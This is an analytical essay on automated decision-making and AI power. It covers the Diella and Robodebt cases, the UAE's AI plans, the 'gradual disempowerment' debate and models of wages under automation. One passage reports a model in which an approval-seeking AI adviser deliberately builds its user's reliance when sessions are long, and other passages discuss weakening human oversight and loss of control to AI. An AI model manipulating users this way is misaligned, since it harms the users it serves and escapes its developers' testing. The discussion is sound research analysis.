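Prices are easy to change, and a pricing mistake rarely binds a company for long. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a theoretical paper, examines what would happen if all the companies in a market let AI agents choose their entire business model. According to the paper, no company is known to do this today. Each agent in the paper's model aims to maximize its own firm's value, can choose from billions of possible plans and learns from the results of the ones it tries.

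The agents eventually learn to predict outcomes almost perfectly, but only for the plans they use. For example, an agent might expect €8 million a year from its present plan and €6 million from selling subscriptions, when subscriptions would really bring in €12 million. It keeps the present plan, earns the €8 million it predicted and never discovers its error about subscriptions. Markets in the model can settle into this state with every company earning high profits. This does not require collusion, as the companies may have found positions that no other company wants to copy.

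In the model, a manager can break the pattern by adding an idea that the AI did not have, but she may decide not to. Suppose she thinks a new plan has a 20% chance of earning €12 million and otherwise earns €5 million. Its average of €6.4 million is less than the €8 million she collects without intervening, so she reasonably leaves the AI alone. She can still intervene, but she has less reason to do so the better the AI performs.

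This should be most worrying where high profits come at customers' expense, as they may at the petrol stations, because the people with the authority to intervene also benefit from those profits. The paper is more hopeful about managers' abilities, since it assumes that people can recognise that they are missing something and present AI agents cannot. Post-human AI could presumably do so too, so managers would have little to add even if they wanted to intervene.

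## Automated government decisions in Albania and Australia

People can't switch welfare agencies the way they can switch petrol stations, so when software makes a government's decisions, they depend on officials, courts and elections to correct its mistakes. This was slow in Australia, where the welfare agency began using a program in July 2016 to raise debts against people who had received benefits, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Nine years later, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and decide public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts.

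### What Diella does

Rama promised that Diella would decide all tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free", Dawn reported. Until then it had been an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September 2025 it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 recently issued documents carried its digital seal, according to a government description in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Sealing a certificate for someone entitled to it is clerical work, and is weak evidence of whether a system could choose between two bids for a motorway.

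Diella's legal role was much smaller than Rama had announced. When President Bajram Begaj appointed the 16-member cabinet, Diella was not on the list. The decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called Diella just a chatbot. The government had published nothing about Diella's training data, code or supervisors.

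The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with OpenAI technology on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to anticor.world (2025). Diella therefore depends on foreign suppliers, unlike SKAI in Kazakhstan. Its face and voice come from the actor Anila Bisha, who has gone to court. According to DW, she says she agreed to their use only for the e-Albania assistant and only for one year, and that nobody told her about the ministerial role.

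Diella's larger role still seems to be in the future. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has said that the government aims to bring AI into public purchasing by the autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. That notice is undated, so she may have meant 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 Diella, still with the title of minister, presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

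When Rama presented that model, he also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which would work on particular purchasing processes. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created; Rama*, he said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of a tender by hand. This plan is more careful than the one he announced in 2025. Losing bidders know the market and have money at stake, so they are probably better at finding a suspicious decision than an official who has to approve hundreds. Rama did not make clear whether the two systems would choose the winners or only help officials choose them.

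### A minister who was never appointed

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages on Diella in two presidential decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure that neither the constitution nor any law provided for. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, about 13 months after the decrees, and published its reasons in November.

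The government won largely because Diella was not a minister. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the majority described it as an AI platform that had no legal personality and could not act independently. Nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. In this kind of case the court can review only general rules, and the disputed passages gave a task to one person, Rama. The members of parliament also lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers, because they had not identified a power of their own that the decrees infringed. The court therefore did not examine the merits.

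Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a human who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a question of image.

The majority also set out principles for later cases. Using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and the official who holds the power remains responsible for what the software does. Agencies need a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had ruled on questions nobody had asked, which could make it harder to bring those questions to court later.

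If Diella or Gjoni ever picks a winner, a losing bidder will at least know whom to hold responsible, whereas it is unclear who is responsible for SKAI's vote. But an official who must sign dozens of recommendations a day will probably not study each one.

### The corruption inquiry

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, under house arrest. Albanian Daily News reported in *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* that the prosecutors suspected people of fixing the results of 12 tenders in advance, mostly large contracts for maintaining government servers. The measures covered eight people, including her deputy, according to Tirana Times.

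The prosecutors accuse the two officials of helping to favour certain companies through unlawful tender criteria. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that they accuse others in the group of intimidating competitors into withdrawing their appeals, and have seized assets worth €40 million from five of the suspects. NOA's *Dorëheqje e vonuar, ikën Mirlinda Karçanaj* (2026) reported that Karçanaj resigned in February 2026 and that Igli Tafa, the former head of the national cybersecurity agency, replaced her. The High Court later replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a duty to report to the authorities. She has defended the agency's work on television and asked that the proceedings not presume her guilt. The prosecutors have not yet proved their accusations, which concern the agency's purchasing and not Diella.

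If the accusations are true, an AI system that judged the bids would not have stopped the scheme. An official could require bidders to have already maintained a certain type of government server when only one company has done so. A system that applied the criteria faithfully would choose that company. It also would not detect that a competitor had dropped an appeal after a threat. Software could help by comparing tenders across many agencies and flagging criteria that only one bidder can meet, but someone outside the suspected group would have to receive the warning and act on it.

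### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, not advanced AI. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed that they earned that amount every fortnight.

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients report to Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefit. Employers reported each worker's total pay to the tax office at the end of the year. The program compared the two sets of records, and when they did not match, it could spread the tax office's total evenly over the period of employment.

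For example, a fruit picker might earn A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year and have no work for the other half, when she claims unemployment benefit and correctly reports that she earned nothing. In 2016 a single person without children received about A$528 a fortnight. Income up to A$104 a fortnight did not reduce the benefit. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 reduced it by 60 cents.

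She earned 13 × $1,200 = $15,600. If her employer's record gave the whole year as her period of employment, the program would assume an income of $15,600/26 = $600 a fortnight. It would then reduce each benefit payment by

0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × (600 − 254) = $282.60

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | $1,200 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | none | $528.00 |
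| Benefit she was entitled to | none | $528.00 |
| Income the program assumed | $600 | $600 |
| Benefit the program allowed | no claim to check | $245.40 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | $282.60 |

Over 13 fortnights this comes to $3,673.80, although she owes nothing. The agency could also add a 10% recovery fee.

The same calculation would give the right debt for someone who actually earned $600 every fortnight and reported none of it. That person and the fruit picker have the same annual total, so somebody has to look at the payslips to tell them apart.

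Before Robodebt, officers investigated about 20,000 income mismatches a year and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, the program sent the recipient a letter telling her to confirm or correct her income online. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the agency treated her average income as her actual income. The first letters did not give the number of the helpline for these cases. By late 2016, the program was starting as many as 20,000 cases a week.

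When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had raised at least $1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. That averages roughly $4,100 per person. The government had collected about $751 million of the money from 381,000 people.

### The people who objected

Several people noticed the problem early, one group of them before the scheme began.

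| Date | Who acted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law | The government went ahead without changing the law |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt | The agency did not appeal, and the scheme continued |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the letters and the burden on recipients | The agency changed its letters and website but kept averaging |
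| August 2018 | An outside law firm gave draft advice that the method had no proper legal basis | The department never asked for a final version |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same view | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |
| November 2019 | Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, won her case in the Federal Court | The government conceded that her debt was invalid |

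Carney's decision shows how an agency can lose a case without having to change anything. Rulings at his level of the tribunal were private and did not bind the agency in other cases. An appeal could have produced a public judgment on the whole method, but the agency did not appeal, so each ruling affected only one recipient. Amato learned of her supposed debt when the government took her tax refund. A legal aid service brought her case to a court, where the judgment was public.

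By then the automated scheme had been running for more than three years. The government promised refunds in May 2020, and in a settlement that November it also agreed to pay $112 million in compensation, less than $300 for each person who had paid a debt.

The Labor Party promised a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, and set one up after winning the 2022 election. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. In her report of July 2023, she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. Holmes also recommended that governments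 explain automated decisions in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules behind them, and consider setting up a body to audit them. In September 2025, after the commission's evidence led to a new claim, the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

Voters, lawyers and judges stopped Robodebt and got people their money back, but more than nine years passed between the first automated letters and the second settlement.

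Officers could have checked the program much faster by picking 400 debts at random and comparing them with payslips. This would have taken a small team perhaps a few weeks. If 20% of the sampled debts had been wrong, the true error rate would very probably have been between 16% and 24%. A rule set in advance could have suspended the program if the error rate reached, say, 5%, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a large fall in prices.

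### Title and power

Albania's Diella has a title and has addressed parliament, but nobody has shown that it has decided any tenders. Australia's Robodebt gained power over hundreds of thousands of people without any official standing, because the agency treated its results as correct unless the recipient could prove otherwise.

The Australian scheme's obscurity also protected it. Each recipient saw only one letter and might well have assumed that the mistake was her own, whereas Diella's appointment made news around the world and the opposition challenged it in court. That attention may have helped Rama. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or programme. According to Fortune (2025), the parliamentary session in which Diella appeared lasted 25 minutes, and the programme passed with 82 votes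 out of 140.

Robodebt's rule was simple enough for Carney to explain its flaw in a few pages, and a recipient with all her payslips could prove the program wrong. More capable AI would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But if it estimated someone's income from her bank records, travel and spending, she and the tribunal might not know which document would prove the estimate wrong.

### The case for automation

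If software issues a permit to everyone who meets the conditions, there is no official to bribe for a favour. Standard procedures can also make it harder to steer contracts to friends. Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on corruption at King's College London, thinks Diella is worth exploring if it could help reduce corruption, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*.

Online services also save time. In Java News' *Nuk pres të më besojë njeri”. Karçanaj thyen heshtjen*, Karçanaj says that over four years e-Albania saved citizens more than 1,700 years of waiting and a billion kilometres of travel. Even if those years are counted round the clock, they come to only about an hour and a half per person per year in a population of about 2.4 million. The claim is therefore quite believable, though it comes from the person who ran the service.

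The evidence on electronic tendering, which involves no AI, is better. Lewis-Faupel, Neggers, Olken and Pande (2016), in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?*, studied public works in India and Indonesia, where regions had adopted electronic tendering at different times. They found no fall in the prices governments paid, but roads in India improved, delays in Indonesia shortened, and winning companies more often came from outside the region. Putting tenders online seems to have helped mainly by letting more companies compete, which a government can do without giving software any role in choosing the winner.

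People also make the kind of mistake found in Robodebt. In 2023 the Ombudsman reported that, from at least 2003 until 2020, Australian officials had spread income from payslips across benefit periods in a way the law did not allow. They did much of this by hand, and the practice lasted far longer than Robodebt.

Automation can remove the fault that made Robodebt so harmful. Since late 2020, Australians on benefits have reported their pay when they receive it, and the agency can fill in the amounts from employers' payroll systems. A program can use this information to calculate the fruit picker's benefit correctly for every fortnight. The choice of data mattered, and so did whether somebody checked that the rule was lawful before applying it to everyone.

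### Plans in the United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government-owned companies. The system would analyse decisions as ministers and directors made them and give technical advice. It would have less formal power than SKAI but would advise far more institutions.

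Two other plans would use AI more extensively in daily administration. In April 2025 the UAE's cabinet approved an office that uses AI to connect laws with court rulings and public services and to suggest changes to legislation. Officials expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for a 2025–2027 digital strategy to automate all its government processes and become the world's first "AI-native" government.

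Automating a process may mean only forwarding a form electronically, so the Abu Dhabi target does not show how many decisions AI agents would make. A program that renews a driving licence when the fee arrives has almost no discretion, while one that decides who gets a business permit or which company to inspect has much more. The drafting office could have more influence than either, because ministers who want laws 70% faster will have less time to question each suggestion.

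The UAE would also have fewer ways to stop a program like Robodebt. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners and cannot vote. The country has no political parties, and its Federal National Council can only advise on laws. A resident who received a false debt notice could still complain or go to court, but no opposition party could promise a royal commission into the program.

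## The argument that economic and political control are lost together

Legal challenges helped end Robodebt, and Australian voters later elected a party that had promised a public inquiry into it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this kind of influence over the economy, culture and the state together, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. A shorter version, *Position*, appeared at a leading machine-learning conference the same year. CBS News brought the idea to a wider public in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026). The paper describes a scenario and, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out, gives no probability or timetable for it.

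### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. Wars and pollution are exceptions, but over the long run people have become richer, more numerous and longer-lived. People have explicit influence through votes and purchases, and implicit influence because these systems depend on them. For example, an army that does not feed its soldiers will stop fighting, whether or not the soldiers can vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

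Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, yet rich countries spend a large part of their budgets on them. But pensioners vote in large numbers, their children work, and nearly every worker expects to retire. Their case shows that formal rights can protect people whose work is not needed, as long as they live among people whose work is. We cannot infer from it what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

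The next premise is that AI will remove the need for people by being cheaper or better than them in almost every role, including management, art and companionship. This requires something close to post-human AI, though such AI could arrive through many small improvements. Physical work might keep people necessary for longer, because the people who repair power lines and run chip factories could halt an AI-run economy until robots can do those jobs.

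AI could also act on existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. A lender that earns money from late fees has a reason to make payment dates easy to miss. Some employees will waive the fee for a customer in hospital or object to a misleading letter, but software that maximised the lender's income might do neither. AI managers are not always stricter than human ones, though. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, excused most of an employee's late arrivals.

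Competition would then penalise organisations that keep relying on people. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a company's directors try to change course against their AI's advice, and the share price plunges because the AI had the better strategy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds an earlier stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants rather than with AI agents. If such a team works faster, it may win even when its work reflects human values less well than that of people working alone. A newspaper whose reporters publish whatever an AI assistant drafts could drive one whose reporters write their own articles out of business, even though neither has replaced its reporters with AI.

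The last premise is that people could not undo the loss. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Most subjects of past dictatorships had little influence, but their rulers still needed soldiers and workers, who could refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such regimes eventually collapsed if they did not meet people's basic needs, and that this limit would disappear if AI did the work. People might then be unable to secure even food and shelter, which could lead to extinction.

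### What happened at more than 20 companies

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) offers some of the best recent evidence on whether companies that adopt AI still need their staff. Armstrong and Shah led a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, manufacturing, finance, insurance and property. According to MIT Sloan, between 2023 and 2025 the researchers interviewed executives who introduced generative AI, managers who oversaw it and employees who used it.

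The investment firm MFS, for example, explored using AI to draft answers to questions from potential clients. Its staff had collected these answers from experts across the firm, and would edit a draft instead. In health care, doctors reviewed notes that software had written from recordings of their appointments. Across the companies, Armstrong and Shah found employees moving from doing a task to supervising it, much as machinists once went from operating a mill by hand to overseeing a programmed one.

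They found no significant layoffs connected with these tools. Companies slowed their hiring of junior software engineers, but it is unclear whether AI caused this or managers were only anticipating its effects. Customer service job postings also fell, but that decline began a year before ChatGPT came out.

People who supervise automated systems can have considerable bargaining power. Pilots can ground an airline by striking, even though the autopilot does much of the flying. But a company might need only one person to check what five people used to write, and that person has less influence if the company can manage without the checks. Armstrong and Shah also report that companies increasingly bought AI tools instead of building their own, so expertise became concentrated among suppliers. This could leave a company dependent on an AI supplier while it becomes less dependent on its staff.

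The study covers established companies, many of them in industries that change slowly. Armstrong and Shah acknowledge that a larger change could come from new companies organised completely differently, which is where competition would do the most to replace people. AI agents appeared only near the end of their research, and at that time looked like an improvement on older office software that hands difficult cases to a person. The interviews ended before the stronger agents of 2026 appeared.

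### How staff cuts could lead to lighter rules

Kulveit and colleagues do not think governments could easily protect workers, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments. For example, suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers in a country where the law requires a person to review every claim it refuses. The insurer replaces 100 handlers with AI and saves $50,000 a year on each, after paying for the software. It spends 2% of the savings, or $100,000 a year, on lobbying against the review rule. If the government relaxes the rule, the insurer can replace more handlers and use the new savings to lobby against other rules.

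How far this goes depends on how many further job cuts each cut makes possible. Call that number g:

g = saving per job × share spent on lobbying × jobs opened to automation per dollar of lobbying

If g stays below 1, the insurer eventually cuts

first cut / (1 − g)

jobs. With a first cut of 100, that means 200 jobs if g is 0.5 and all 1,000 if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the cuts continue until no handlers are left. In this example each cut pays for $1,000 of lobbying a year, so g reaches 1 only if $1,000 is enough to expose one more job. A feedback loop can therefore be real and still stop early.

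The value of g could also change over time. When a government relaxes a rule, the insurer's rivals benefit too, so each company has a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying. A trade association can overcome this by collecting money from all of them. A union that opposes the change loses members and fees as handlers lose their jobs. This would raise g just as workers most need the union, so their economic loss could become a political one.

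The evidence for the loop gets weaker from one link to the next. Companies can replace some staff with AI, but the MIT study found little of this. It is also doubtful how much money they gain. Krass, in an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, cites a 2025 MIT report in which 95% of organisations had earned no return on generative AI. Companies surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta reported an average productivity gain of 1.8% from AI in 2025. Both figures describe an early stage, when companies had paid for the tools but barely reorganised their work.

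Companies in many industries have used money to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which influenced both politics and culture, but only as an analogy. It only partly supports their argument, because many governments later restricted smoking and tobacco advertising despite the industry's wealth. No one has shown a company using AI to cut jobs, spending the savings to change a law, and then cutting more jobs as a result of the change. The claim that such a loop would become impossible to stop is conjecture.

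Other writers put the start of the process elsewhere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a simpler path, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they cannot afford to live. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also claims that recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. This goes further than the evidence. During the 2020 American election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months and found no measurable change in how polarised they were. The experiment cannot rule out slower effects, or effects that appear only when a whole society uses the algorithm.

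### How to notice it early

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its part in major corporate decisions, the cultural content it produces and its use in policy and law, as EconoTimes reports. A rise in these numbers could be good news. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of AI that writes everyone's code, which may just mean that people get more done. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use AI. Tests of what people can still do without it would help as well:

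| Where AI's share rises | Why this could be harmless | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output | People still decide what to produce and share in the income | Whether wages still provide much of the government's tax revenue |
| Corporate decisions | Directors understand the advice and sometimes reject it | How often they overrule the AI, and whether the company suffers when they do |
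| Cultural content | People enjoy it and could easily stop | Whether their opinions change after some weeks without it |
| Policy and law | Officials use it to save time | How well an office works during a planned week without AI |

Human supervisors need testing too. According to EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may pay less attention, and that prolonged automation may erode the skills they need to supervise the agent. The insurer could hide 200 deliberately wrong decisions among the thousands that its handlers review each month. If the handlers caught 90% of them in the first year and only 60% in the third, the company would know that its human oversight was weakening long before its customers did. Armstrong and Shah suggest a similar test, modelled on the random extra checks that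 keep airport security staff attentive.

Such tests can detect a loss of control inside one office. Knowing when a whole society should act is harder, and Kulveit and colleagues do not say which thresholds should trigger a response. If their argument is right, waiting for clear proof would be risky, because the people who need to act would be losing influence in the meantime.

### Remedies and their side effects

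Kulveit and colleagues discuss some remedies that would slow the replacement of people. Governments could require human oversight, limit AI autonomy in selected areas or tax the revenue that AI generates. Other remedies would strengthen people's influence through better democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests and can still compete. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole economy or political system aligned with people. They acknowledge that restrictions could sacrifice some of AI's benefits and work poorly without international coordination, and that companies might try to get around them. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

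They warn that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, and oil states offer some evidence for this. A tax on AI revenue would slow job losses, but it could also create this problem by making the government more dependent on AI companies. Paying the proceeds directly to citizens might help, since voters would notice any cut, but the government would still depend on the companies for the money.

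Requiring human oversight would achieve little if the insurer's handlers approved every refusal in a few seconds. The hidden-error test would make the rule much stronger. For instance, the rule could require an insurer to stop automatic refusals whenever its handlers caught fewer than 80% of the errors.

### Whether AI advisers would protect people

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers could, at little extra cost, make each AI system do what its user intends. As with the production web, the reasoning is that loyal AI would warn people in time and help them cooperate. Paul Christiano has made a similar argument.

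An adviser can also weaken the person it advises. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model where the adviser's messages can increase the share of a person's behaviour that follows its advice. The adviser's reward is the person's approval in each round. It does best by simply answering if the relationship is short, but if the relationship is long enough, it does better by first making the person more reliant, which brings more approval in later rounds. In one example, the adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16.

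A developer who tested that adviser only in 15-round conversations would find nothing wrong with it, but the same reward could lead it to manipulate a user it remembers for years. Oberman finds that a fixed limit on the adviser's influence also limits what the user can lose, and that erasing its memory often enough removes its incentive to manipulate, though neither measure recovers what the user has already lost.

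This shows that a developer could easily build a disloyal adviser by accident and miss the problem in testing. It does not refute Greenblatt, because an adviser that seeks approval at its user's expense is not doing what the user intends.

Even a loyal adviser might not help someone who refuses to listen. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has considered the possibility that an AI which only satisfies people's preferences cannot make them wiser than they are. Someone might want to avoid thinking about a threat and also want to survive it, and a system that obeyed the first wish would leave them exposed. Overriding that wish would make them safer but give them less control. Christiano has argued in a related case that people who care little about the distant future would lose some influence over it, without everyone else losing theirs. If the same is true of people who ignore good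 advice, humanity as a whole would keep control, but only a small minority who listened might hold it.

### Whether voters could stop it

Fabien Roger, also an AI safety researcher, asks why a politician could not win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy served AI. He doubts that AI-made media could fool everyone about something so visible. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their economic power to shape public opinion and policy well before people were starving, and that AI could make it harder for citizens to organise.

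Roger's objection is strongest for a sudden or obvious harm. New York and California passed laws against some uses of pricing software within a few years of the rent cases becoming public, and voters did not need to understand the software to dislike high rents. A slow loss of influence gives voters less to react to. People would have the most power to prevent it in the early years, while companies and governments still needed their work, but they would also be getting richer then and see little reason to act. By the time they noticed the loss, strikes might no longer put pressure on companies or governments. How much this matters depends on how long votes remain effective after strikes stop working.

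Another reason for optimism is that past automation made people richer overall. Armstrong and Shah describe a 1956 hearing in the United States Capitol where witnesses praised the new computing machines and the union leader George Meany asked whether the machines would cause "large-scale social dislocations". Seventy years later, most adults who want to work still can. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and under 2% do today, but the farmers' descendants found other jobs.

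Kulveit and colleagues answer that people were still needed for everything earlier machines couldn't do. Horses, too, were still needed while machines could do only part of their work. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations, and the United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Once engines could do nearly all their work, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960. A century of rising demand did not predict what would happen when a complete substitute arrived. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, so the comparison supports the claim about jobs much better than the claim about political power.

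### Rule by AI or rule by a few people

Greenblatt and Roger think AI could help a small group of people gain enormous power. They are less convinced that everyone, including the people at the top, would lose control. Roger asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, that ends with AI holding power instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. He could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and Critch's production web scenario does not explain this either.

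Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that people could become seriously disempowered even without the large failures Roger had assumed away, such as a global war. Roger also assumed that no powerful society would give AI systems strong rights, such as the right to own property, before it was confident that they were aligned. Douglas expected this assumption to fail first. So far, though, most lawmakers who have acted on the question have moved to deny AI legal personality, as in Idaho and Utah. Douglas also said that he cares about gradual disempowerment partly because it makes an outright AI takeover more likely, as a race between developers does. If so, gradual disempowerment would be mainly a condition that worsens ordinary misalignment rather than a separate danger.

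The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that solving alignment is necessary but not enough to prevent the problem. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors and a former team lead at Anthropic, argues that obedient AI could still undermine democracy. A government with an obedient army and tax office might not need anyone else's consent. His argument supports the fear that most people could lose their influence, but the government would still be in control.

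*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled before AI could replace people in most roles, people would still be needed and could still bargain. The same would be true if a conflict cut off the supply of chips. But an interruption after people had lost the skills to run essential services could itself be disastrous.

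People also disagree about whether losing control would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours describes a possible future in which benevolent AI runs society and people flourish, and another in which people knowingly hand the future to AI systems they consider worthy successors. It worries more about an unintended handover that few people would endorse. Which of these outcomes occurred would depend on who still had influence when the important decisions were made.

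Roger's dispute with the paper matters for what governments should do. If a few owners would keep control, competition law, broad ownership and limits on political spending would address much of the danger. If the owners would lose control too, those measures might only give more people a share in something nobody could control.

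## Whether owning capital would protect people

Fabien Roger could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power to AI. Even if he is right, that is reassuring only for people who own shares, and most people live mainly on wages. Workers receive about 60 cents of each dollar the American economy produces (the labour share), and owners receive the other 40 (the capital share), according to The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026). If AI did most of the work, owners might receive nearly all of each dollar.

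### How more machines change the split

One standard formula for a country's output is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and chips), L is the amount of human work, and a is the weight of capital in production. The number r sets how easily machines can replace people. Economists usually quote it as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is above 1 when r is positive. In a competitive market, where workers and machines earn what the last one hired adds to output, the capital share is

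aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

Let a be 0.4 and start with one unit each of capital and work. Then multiply capital by 100 without adding any workers:

| | Start | 100 times the capital, r = 0.5 | 100 times the capital, r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Capital share | 40% | 87% | 6% |
| Owners' income | 0.40 | 18.4 | 0.15 |
| Workers' income | 0.60 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

If r is negative, owners earn less from a hundred machines than they did from one. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) compares them to the owners of wells in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined earnings fall, while the people who drink it gain. Machines that need a human operator are like this, because extra machines are of little use without more workers to operate them. Robots that need no operator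 would stay useful however many there were, and r would be positive.

So far, capital does not seem to have replaced labour easily. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this for the United States. They therefore reject the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the accumulation of capital has been widening inequality for centuries. But they expect it to do so once AI and robots can do any job.

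Workers' income rises in both columns of the table, more than fourfold when r is 0.5, so wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. But the table keeps a at 0.4, and better machines could raise it. If a rose to 0.8 before anyone had built more machines, workers' income would drop from 0.60 to 0.20. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how quickly machines are added compared with how quickly a rises.

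### Wages once machines can do every job

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. Its model divides work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more of these tasks. Output requires every task, so a shortage in one limits how much the others can contribute.

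For example, give each worker four machines, let a machine do any automated task as well as a person, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. Their equations then give:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines take over some tasks and people become the scarce input in the rest. Later, wages fall because too many people compete for the remaining tasks. In this example, the wage is lowest when machines can do K/(K + L), or four fifths, of the tasks. From then on, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and they earn the same per hour as a machine.

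More capital can reverse the fall in wages as long as some tasks still require a person. If machines can do 90% of the tasks, raising the number of machines per worker from four to 99 raises the wage from 1 to about 30. If machines can do every task, the wage stays at 1. Wages therefore depend heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks, and forecasts of AI are least reliable about those tasks.

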